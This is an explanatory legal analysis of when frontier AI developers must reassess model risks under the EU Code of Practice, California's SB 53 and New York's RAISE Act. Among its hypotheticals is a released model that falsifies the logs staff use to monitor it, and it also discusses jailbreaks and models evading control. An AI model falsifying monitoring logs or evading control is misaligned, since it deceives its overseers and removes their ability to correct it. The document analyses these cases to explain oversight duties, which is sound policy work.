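# When frontier AI developers must redo a risk assessment under the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

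## The three sets of rules and the risks they cover

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Before releasing a model, the developer usually carries out a risk assessment. Its staff, sometimes with outside testers, examine whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or whether it could escape the developer's control, and they judge whether the safeguards are good enough. That judgment applies to the model as tested. Afterwards, users find ways around the safeguards, the developer adds tools or trains the model further, and researchers learn how to draw more capability from it. Eventually the assessment becomes unreliable and the developer has to do a reassessment, repeating all or part of the original. A trigger is an event or finding that makes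 a reassessment, a review or a report due.

Three sets of rules affect when a frontier AI developer must redo a risk assessment: the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). The EU Code states the conditions under which a company must run the full assessment again. The two state laws mostly leave those conditions to the company, which writes and publishes its own safety rules and must then follow them. The conditions apply only to the companies, models and risks that each set of rules covers, and the EU and the two states differ a good deal on all three.

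### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The Code is based on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence. The Act's heaviest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model qualifies once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A company whose model crosses this threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and may argue that the model is an exception. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of these models, can also designate a model below the threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS.

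Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. CSIS describes these duties as broadly worded, with no detail on how to comply. That is fair, since the article sets no timetable for risk assessment and lists no events that would reopen one. A recital, which is explanatory and not itself binding, adds that providers should assess and reduce systemic risks continuously over the model's life.

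Codes of practice are meant to supply the missing detail, and Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for getting them written. Independent experts led the drafting of the current Code, which was published in July 2025. Only its Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk. Companies that sign the chapter (signatories) promise to follow its Commitments, each of which is divided into more specific Measures. A signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out its standing rules for assessing and reducing systemic risk. It must also submit a Model Report to the AI Office explaining why a particular model's risks are acceptable.

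Signing the Code is voluntary. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes the Code as a guide for demonstrating compliance with the Act and adds that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory could therefore follow every Measure and the Commission could still find that it had breached Article 55. In practice, signing makes a company's dealings with the regulator more predictable, because the Commission promised in its July 2025 guidelines to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code.

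The Commission's list of signatories from August 2025 includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that did not sign are still bound by Article 55 if they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market. They must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way, and according to the guidelines, they may receive more requests for information. But the Code's triggers for redoing a risk assessment do not bind them. If Meta's assessment of a model went out of date, the Commission would have to rely on Article 55's general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, using the Code as evidence of good practice.

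The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the measures the Commission can then take. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a developer can have an older model in this grace period and a newer one that gets none.

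In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the "digital omnibus", that would leave the AI Act's duties on model providers largely unchanged. The proposal kept both Article 55 and the August 2026 start of enforcement. Its main effect on the Act would be to postpone the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

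The state laws set their threshold ten times higher. Both define a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) includes in that total any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so further training can push a model past the threshold after its first release. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

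Most of the duties relevant here depend on the revenue test. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, must report critical safety incidents (four listed kinds of event) to the state, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But a smaller developer's transparency report contains only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use.

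Only large developers have to do the following:

- write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which covers ten subjects, among them thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside evaluators and the response to incidents;
- review that framework at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons;
- summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, and the results, in the transparency report;
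- send the state summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless another reasonable schedule applies.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act independently requires developers to assess each model for catastrophic risk. The required assessments are those set out in the developer's own framework. A start-up with a 10^26-operation model and $100 million in revenue needs no framework, so neither law requires it to assess the model even once.

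CSIS cites a count from the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, lists three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the EU's top tier would include about eighteen models, and the state laws would cover three, from two companies. The count is an outside estimate and warrants some caution. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that must register under the RAISE Act, although no Anthropic model is among Epoch's three. A single unreleased model, or a training run still in progress, can make a company a frontier developer. But the framework duties cover only the company's frontier models, so a widely used model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU rules and outside both state laws.

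SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026).

New York's law has had two quite different texts. The legislature passed the first in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the condition that the legislature also pass changes she had agreed with it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) noted at the time that the statute she signed still identified covered developers by their spending on computing. In the version that CSIS describes, the law covered models above 10^26 operations that had cost at least $100 million in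 computing, along with cheaper models made by distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs).

Hochul signed the promised changes on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Although New York calls such a bill a chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the whole earlier article and replaces it with a new one, much of it word for word the same as SB 53. It adopts the $500 million test, replaces the June 2025 bill's wording on incidents with California's definition of a critical safety incident, and moves the effective date to 1 January 2027. Much commentary from 2025 describes the repealed text.

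The RAISE Act still differs from SB 53 in some ways. It applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. SB 53 has neither limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The two laws require nearly identical frameworks (the law firm calls them identical). SB 53 requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while the RAISE Act requires one "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them. This makes a vague framework a little harder to defend in New York, which could matter because developers set their own triggers for redoing a risk assessment in the framework.

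New York has also created an oversight office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that Marc Gilman, a former compliance chief at an AI security company, would run the rollout as deputy director. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the state attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January, providing their identity, ownership and contacts but no information about risk.

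The New York State Senate text also allows DIGIT to implement the law by regulation and to consider extra reporting or publication requirements, such as what a developer discloses after a critical safety incident. It does not mention a power to order a reassessment. DIGIT could perhaps achieve a similar result by requiring developers to publish the date and scope of their latest assessment, but news coverage up to late November 2026 did not mention any proposed rule.

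### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

The EU and the states also have different definitions of the risk a developer must assess. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage.

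The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to treat four specified risks as systemic for every model in the class. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, using what they learn from monitoring the model after release and from serious incidents and near misses (when a serious incident could have happened but did not). The list of systemic risks for a given model can therefore grow after release.

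California and New York share a definition of catastrophic risk that is much narrower than the EU Code's. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain attacks or crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

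| | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by lowering the barriers for malicious actors | Giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing such a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | A cyberattack by the model with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
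| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | The model evading the control of its developer or user |
| Manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Outside the definition |
| Crime by the model itself | No separate entry | Conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it |
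| Other risks | Any further systemic risk that the signatory identifies | Outside the definition |
| Size of harm | Significant impact, no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |

The row on cyberattacks matters most for misuse. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find a weakness in hospital software and write the code to exploit it, checking each step, and the attack does $2 billion of damage. This is clearly a cyber offence under the EU Code, but it probably does not count under the state definition, because people supervised the attack throughout. An attack that an AI agent ran alone after a single instruction probably would count. Neither statute explains how much human involvement is "meaningful", and much real misuse will probably fall between these two cases. The weapons part of the state definition has no condition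 about human involvement, so it covers a person who gets expert-level help from a model with a pathogen, provided the possible harm is large enough.

The state definition also requires the harm to come from a "single incident", so a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each fall outside it, even though they total $2 billion. The EU definition depends on reach and scale, so harm spread thinly across many victims can qualify.

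The state definition also has three exclusions. The first covers risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The second covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third covers risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore rely on this exclusion if the information is in a textbook, but not if it is otherwise available only from a competitor's chatbot. Under a separate clause, losses in share value do not count as property damage.

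The EU's broader wording is harder to apply. A company can check a forecast against 50 deaths more easily than against a "significant impact", and the Code leaves signatories to set and justify their own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable. But for any given model, the EU rules require the assessment to cover more dangers, so more kinds of later evidence can undermine it.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

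Federal law could override both state laws. SB 53 contains a clause to that effect. New York's act has none, but the US Constitution ranks valid federal law above state law anyway. Each state also allows its agency to designate a federal incident-reporting standard that developers can follow instead of the state's, if it is at least substantially equivalent.

Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to stop states enforcing their AI laws. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also set up a task force to bring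 such challenges in court, which it must win because an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

The 2026 proposals to override state AI laws have offered something in return. A bipartisan House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the suspension covers laws on AI development, which is what SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. If either draft became law, a developer's published framework, including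 any triggers written into it, might lose its legal force in both states. The federal text would determine what replaced them.

Illinois has also enacted SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the California and New York laws. Unlike them, it requires outside evaluation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the Democratic victory in November's midterm elections to leave the differing state laws in place for now, but to make a federal standard more likely later. As of early December 2026, SB 53 is in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January.

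## Redoing an assessment, reviewing a framework, publishing a report and reporting an incident

After releasing a model, a developer may have to assess it again, review its own safety framework, publish or update a document, or notify an authority of an event. Summaries of these laws often merge these separate duties, although only a reassessment produces new evidence about how dangerous the model is.

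A developer can review its framework, publish a report or report an incident without retesting the model. Suppose a large developer in California discovers in March that its released model has been falsifying the logs that staff use to monitor it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This is a critical safety incident under SB 53, so the company reports it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. In April, the company reviews its framework and adds a rule about tamper-proof logs. Two weeks later, it publishes the new version with its reasons for the change. The company has complied with SB 53 without rerunning any tests, unless its framework required them. In the same situation, a signatory of the EU Code would almost certainly have to reassess the model, because the deception would undermine the signatory's reasons for judging the risk acceptable.

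*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), for example, merges these duties. It states that SB 53 requires providers to assess a model's systemic risks, and to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to an AI system. But any duty to assess comes from the developer's own framework, and a developer that deploys a substantially modified model does not have to justify the modification in its transparency report. SB 53 requires a justification only for material changes to the framework. The short summary above the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also lists assessing catastrophic risks among developers' duties, as if the statute required it directly.

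### Lighter and full assessments under the EU Code

Measure 1.2 of the Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires signatories to assess systemic risk continuously and to carry out a full assessment at certain points.

The continuous part consists of "lighter-touch" model evaluations, such as automated tests, along with monitoring after release and information about serious incidents. The signatory runs the lighter evaluations at trigger points, such as a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a wider release or access to a new tool. Even the EU Code lets the signatory choose these points, but it requires the signatory to describe and justify them in its Framework.

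Depending on the results, the signatory broadens or deepens its assessment, or starts the full process. For instance, if an automated test suggests that a model has become better at finding software flaws, the signatory could begin with a larger set of cyber tests.

The full process has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks from the model, and develop scenarios for each.
2. Analyse each risk. This involves gathering outside information, testing the model, modelling how the harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.
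3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in the Framework, leaving a safety margin for problems such as weak testing or safeguards that users get around.
4. If the risks are not acceptable, add safety or security measures and start again from step 1.

A signatory can leave this loop only by determining that the risks are acceptable. Until then, Measure 4.2 requires it to keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also do this if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

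Signatories must complete the full process before placing a model on the market. They must repeat it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks no longer holds (Measure 7.6, first paragraph). They must also repeat it under the third paragraph, which requires six-monthly updates for their most capable models, with some exceptions. A disappointing result in a lighter evaluation therefore makes the full process compulsory only if it gives the signatory reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds.

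The full process is also much more rigorous than the lighter evaluations. It must meet the standards in Appendix 3 of the Code, which Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces on an unofficial website. Testers must work at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the relevant malicious users would, and they must examine how far people have already circumvented the safeguards. The appendix gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations and generally requires independent outside evaluators. Lighter evaluations need not meet any of these standards, so a signatory cannot replace a full reassessment with automated tests.

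### Reusing earlier results

A signatory that redoes the full process must go through every step, but it need not repeat "parts of the model's previous systemic risk assessments that are still appropriate".

Suppose researchers publish a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that works on a model its developer has not changed. The developer could probably keep its earlier measurements of what the model knows about pathogens, if it made them on a version without safeguards. But it would have to retest the safeguards, re-estimate the risk, and decide again whether it is acceptable.

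This permission is sensible because repeating a valid month-long test would take staff time away from the part of the assessment in doubt. But the signatory itself decides which parts are still valid, so a company in a hurry could carry over almost everything. Measure 10.1 partly limits this risk by requiring signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and provide this information to the AI Office on request. The Office could then ask why a company had relied on an old result.

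New evidence about one model can also reopen the assessment of another. Appendix 2 allows a signatory to do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A reference model loses that status if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work it skipped.

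### Reviewing the Framework under the EU Code

Measure 1.3 requires a different exercise, the Framework assessment, which examines the company's rules and whether it follows them. It has two parts:

- **Adequacy:** whether the processes in the Framework are appropriate for the risks of the signatory's models, given how it develops, releases and uses them now and expects to over the next 12 months.
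- **Adherence:** whether the signatory has followed the Framework since the last such assessment, why it departed from it where it did, and what it must do to keep following it. If this reveals a risk of future lapses, the signatory must make a plan to fix them.

A Framework assessment is due every 12 months, or sooner if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or its own adherence, or will do so. The Code gives three examples of such grounds:

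- The signatory will change how it develops models, and can reasonably foresee that the change will make the risks of at least one model unacceptable.
- Serious incidents or near misses, involving its own models or similar ones, probably indicate that the risks of at least one of its models are unacceptable.
- The risks from at least one of its models have changed materially or are likely to, for example because safeguards have become less effective or the model has developed new capabilities.

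All of these grounds refer to the risks of particular models, so the same event will often require both a Framework assessment and a reassessment of the model, and completing one does not satisfy the other. If a software bug disables the filter that blocks dangerous answers, a Framework assessment might find that the rules were sound and that staff followed them. The signatory would still have to determine whether the model's risk was acceptable without the filter. A company that skips an outside evaluation promised in its Framework has not adhered to the Framework, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

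If the Framework needs changing afterwards, the signatory must update it without undue delay and record what changed and why. It must give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of approving it.

### Publishing and updating documents

Under Measure 7.6 of the EU Code of Practice, an updated Model Report must contain information based on the results of the full assessment process, so a signatory that rewrites the report without reassessing the model breaches the Code. The AI Office receives the updated report within five business days of its approval. The public may receive nothing, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

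In California and New York, the main public document about a model is the transparency report, which is due before or at the same time as deployment. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and basic facts about the model's release, languages, types of output and use. A large frontier developer must also summarise its risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and describe the other steps it took to follow its framework for that model. It can put this in a model card or system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish at launch. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

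Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to third parties for purposes other than developing or testing it. If the model stays on the market unchanged for two years, neither law requires a second report, even if the developer has learned that the first understated the model's risks.

The statutes do not specify whether a developer must correct an old report, but their ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply. A state attorney general could argue that a company is still making a statement if it leaves a report on its website after learning that the report is wrong. The company would probably reply that both laws exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, and that its report met this test when published.

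### Whether the state laws require reassessment of a deployed model

Neither state law independently requires a developer to assess a model for the first time or to reassess it after deployment. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and SB 53 both require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and to review it once a year. Model assessments appear only as something the framework describes or the developer summarises. One of the framework's ten required subjects is how the developer reviews assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, but the developer of a model already on the market has made the decision to deploy it.

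SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document with no assessment procedure would not qualify. But a company could satisfy this definition with a procedure that assesses each model once, before release.

The provision on internal use is a better argument for a duty to reassess. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) interpret the state laws as requiring quarterly or other regular reports on catastrophic risk from internal use, which would imply fairly regular assessments. But the statutes require a summary of "any assessment" of that risk, which most naturally means any assessment the developer has carried out. On that reading, a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise.

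A regulator could respond that a quarterly schedule makes little sense unless developers assess their models regularly. This argument is a little stronger in New York. Under New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), a developer needs the oversight office's agreement to use a different schedule. In California, a developer can set a reasonable schedule itself and inform the state in writing. In both states, though, the provision covers only risks from the company's internal use of its models, so it would not require a new assessment of how the public might misuse them.

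The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but neither law requires the response to include testing the model again. The state's incident form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. A developer that later learns more "may" file an amended report.

The penalty section of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also suggests that developers have no separate duty to reassess a model. It covers developers who fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited statement, fail to report an incident, or fail to comply with their own framework, but it does not list failure to reassess a model.

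New York's repealed text came closer than the current law to requiring reassessment. The version on the legal website Counsel Stack required developers to review their safety protocols annually "to account for any changes to the capabilities of their frontier models", which would have been hard to do without checking whether those capabilities had changed. The current law also requires a yearly review but does not mention capabilities.

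A developer that promises reassessments in its framework is legally bound to carry them out, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. How much this achieves depends on what the developer promises, because the state laws set "no minimum standard for this plan", as Delaney and colleagues point out. The laws require the framework to discuss ten subjects, but they set no minimum for how often a developer must reassess a model.

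The EU position differs even for companies that have not signed the Code. The AI Act's general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, covers risks from a model's use. Since use continues after release, a provider would struggle to argue that one assessment before launch was always enough.

The table sets out the four duties under each regime. The California section numbers refer to the state's Business and Professions Code, and the New York ones to its General Business Law.

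| Duty | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess a released model again | Measure 1.2: lighter evaluations throughout; full process when Measure 7.6, first or third paragraph, applies | No separate duty; § 22757.12(a) makes the developer follow its own framework | No separate duty; § 1421(1) makes the developer follow its own framework |
| Review the safety framework | Measure 1.3: every 12 months, or sooner on reasonable grounds | § 22757.12(b): at least once a year | § 1421(2): at least once a year |
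| Publish, update or submit a document | Measures 1.4, 7.6 and 7.7: Framework and Model Report updates to the AI Office; Measure 10.2: public summaries where necessary | § 22757.12(b): changed framework; § 22757.12(c): transparency report; § 22757.12(d): internal-use summaries to the state | § 1421(2): changed framework; § 1421(3): transparency report; § 1422(2): internal-use summaries to the state |
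| Notify an authority of an event | Measure 9.3: first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | § 22757.13(c): within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | § 1422(3): within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

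## The EU test: when the reasons for judging a model's risk acceptable no longer hold

The Code's main trigger for repeating the full risk assessment depends on the signatory's own argument that the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, each Model Report must contain a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how the signatory decided to go ahead.

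Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update the Model Report once it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The full assessment process has to come first. Samwald and colleagues list five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the signatory listed under Measure 7.2 has come true.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (such as the tools it can use) have changed or will change materially.
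3. The model's use, or its integration into other AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
4. Serious incidents or near misses have occurred, involving the model or a similar one.
5. Developments have materially undermined the earlier tests as a guide to real-world behaviour, materially improved the state of the art in testing, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

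A justification can be undermined even if its conclusion is still correct. The company need only believe that its stated reasons no longer properly support the claim that the risk is acceptable, not that the risk has become unacceptable. After going through the full process, it might reach the same conclusion on better evidence.

### A worked justification

Suppose a signatory releases a model that knows a good deal about pathogens. Its justification (with invented figures) has three parts:

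- **An evaluation score:** with its safeguards off, the model correctly answers 40% of a set of difficult laboratory questions. The company's Framework puts the next risk tier at 50%.
- **A safeguard's success rate:** a filter stops 99% of the harmful requests that testers send.
- **An assumption about access:** only businesses whose identity the company has checked can use the model, so it expects about 1,000 harmful requests a year.

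Multiplying these figures (1,000 × 1% × 40%) gives four useful answers to harmful requests a year. The company considers up to 20 acceptable but keeps half of that as a safety margin, so its working limit is 10. Real estimates are much rougher, and Measure 3.4 allows a purely qualitative one such as "moderate". The table lists a finding that would undermine each part of the company's reasoning.

| Part of the justification | Finding | New estimate per year | Effect |
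|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 40% | With better prompts and tools, researchers raise the score to 60% | 6 | Within the limit of 10, but past the 50% risk tier |
| Filter stops 99% | A new jailbreak reduces this to 90% | 40 | Over the limit |
| Only vetted businesses have access | A reseller sells access to anyone, and harmful requests rise to 20,000 | 80 | Over the limit |

The higher score undermines the justification even though the estimate is still below 10. For the four risks the Code specifies, Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and the Framework must describe the safeguards each tier needs. The company justified releasing a model below the 50% tier, but it now has a model above that tier.

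Smaller findings can also add up. Suppose that over several months harmful requests rise to 1,500, the filter's success rate slips to 98.5%, and better prompting raises the score to 48%. Separately, these changes would give estimates of 6, 6 and 4.8, all within the limit, but together they give 10.8. A company that considered each finding on its own would conclude each time that nothing material had happened. Since Measure 7.6 refers to the justification as a whole, the company should consider the combined effect of the findings.

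### "Reasonable grounds" when a company has not looked

The most natural reading of "reasonable grounds" is objective. If a company holds information that would lead a competent assessor to doubt the justification, it cannot avoid the duty by saying its managers had no doubts. But the wording seems to cover only information the company has, and the time allowed for an update runs from when the signatory "becomes aware" of the grounds. If the reseller in the example stops checking customers and nobody at the company notices, the update is probably not yet due.

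The Code deals with this mainly through a separate duty in Measure 3.5, which requires signatories to monitor a model after release, partly to find out whether its Model Report needs updating. They must consider methods such as bug bounties, searches of known malware and public forums, and records of users breaking the rules, although no single method is compulsory. A signatory that offers its own products built on the model must monitor the model in those products. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

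A signatory that avoided looking would therefore breach Measure 3.5, even if it did not breach Measure 7.6. The AI Office could go further and argue that a company has reasonable grounds whenever proper monitoring would have revealed them. This argument is supported by one of the Code's recitals, which provides for a "purposive interpretation" focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But the phrase "becomes aware" is hard to reconcile with a duty based on facts the company never learned, so inadequate monitoring would be the easier breach to prove.

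Information may also fail to reach the staff responsible for the Model Report. For example, an analyst who investigates abusive accounts may know that the filter is failing when those staff do not. The company would struggle to argue that it was unaware of something its analyst had documented. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation, which should make such gaps less likely.

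Measure 7.6 requires grounds for belief, which is a higher standard than the Code sets for incident reports. Those are due when a signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. An anonymous post claiming to have broken the filter would probably not meet the higher standard, though it would be a good reason to run a quick test. If the test reproduced the attack on dangerous requests, the company would have grounds for belief.

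### What "materially" excludes

The Code's glossary does not define "materially", but the word must at least exclude findings that leave the argument intact, such as a jailbreak that only gets the model to swear. The closest guidance is in Appendix 2.2, on comparing a model with a safe reference model, which lets signatories disregard minor increases in capability that "result in no material increase in the systemic risk". If the same approach applies to Measure 7.6, whether a finding is material depends on its effect on the risk, not the size of the technical change behind it.

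The safety margin makes this harder. In the example, the three small changes brought the estimate to 10.8, above the working limit of 10 but well below the 20 that the company considers acceptable. The company could argue that the margin exists to absorb such changes, and Measure 4.1 does require it to account for later improvements in capability and for users getting around safeguards.

But a margin protects against what the company does not yet know. Once the company has measured a decline in the filter's performance, that decline belongs in the estimate, and the company still needs a margin for the next surprise. Measure 4.1 also requires signatories to include the margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, so a new decision based on 10.8 would find the model's risk unacceptable. The better view is therefore that a finding is material if it uses up part of the margin that the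 justification relied on. A rise from 4 to 6 would not do so, because the full margin of 10 would remain.

One recital makes scrutiny proportionate to the risk, which supports ignoring small doubts about minor dangers. Another supports taking doubts seriously, because it invokes the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. Together, they suggest that a modest doubt about a safeguard against biological weapons should count as material more readily than a similar doubt about a less severe risk.

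### Whether a listed example is enough by itself

The Code calls the five grounds "examples of such grounds", which could mean two things. On a strict reading, any listed event automatically gives a signatory reasonable grounds, so a single near miss involving a competitor's similar model would require the full process. On a looser reading, a listed event counts only if it casts material doubt on the justification.

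The strict reading has some support in the text. Measure 1.3, on reviewing the Framework, mentions incidents and near misses only if they are likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. Measure 7.6 has no such qualification, and the drafters could easily have added one.

Still, the strict reading leads to odd results. It would require a full reassessment when a company removes a model's access to the internet, because the model's affordances have changed materially, even though the change probably makes the model safer. Measure 1.2 also lets signatories choose, after a serious incident, between broadening the assessment and running the full process, and the strict reading would remove that choice.

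The looser reading is therefore more convincing for most of the list. The exception is a condition that the signatory listed under Measure 7.2. The signatory has already said that its justification would fail in those circumstances, so it can hardly argue later that the justification still holds. The last ground mostly has the test built into its wording, since evidence that an assessment is materially inaccurate also undermines a justification based on it. For the other listed events, a sensible approach is to presume that an update is due unless the signatory can explain why its reasons still hold. It should record that explanation in case the AI Office asks for it.

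Companies may write the looser reading into their own rules. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a template for such rules based mainly on the Code. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) requires an update when there is reason to believe that "a material change in the systemic risk landscape" has undermined the original assessment. It then lists events much like the Code's, but omits the case where a condition listed in the Model Report has come true.

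The word "change" could also be too narrow. If a company discovers that it scored its original test wrongly, its justification no longer holds, even though the risk landscape is the same. The template partly covers this case by listing doubts about the validity of evaluations. METR cautions that the template may not fully adhere to the Code, and a signatory that copied this passage would still have to apply the wider test in Measure 7.6.

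### How long an update may take

Signatories should complete an update within "a reasonable amount of time" of becoming aware of the grounds for it. The Code gives no number of days, but a company that deliberately changes a model must finish the update before releasing the change.

Other periods in the Code suggest a range for how long a reassessment might take. The copy of the appendices on Zacherl's website gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of how to search for outside evaluators. Allowing at least another 20 business days for the tests, a company with no evaluators would need about eight weeks before it could re-estimate the risk and approve a new report. A company that already had evaluators under contract and only needed to retest a filter could finish in perhaps half that time.

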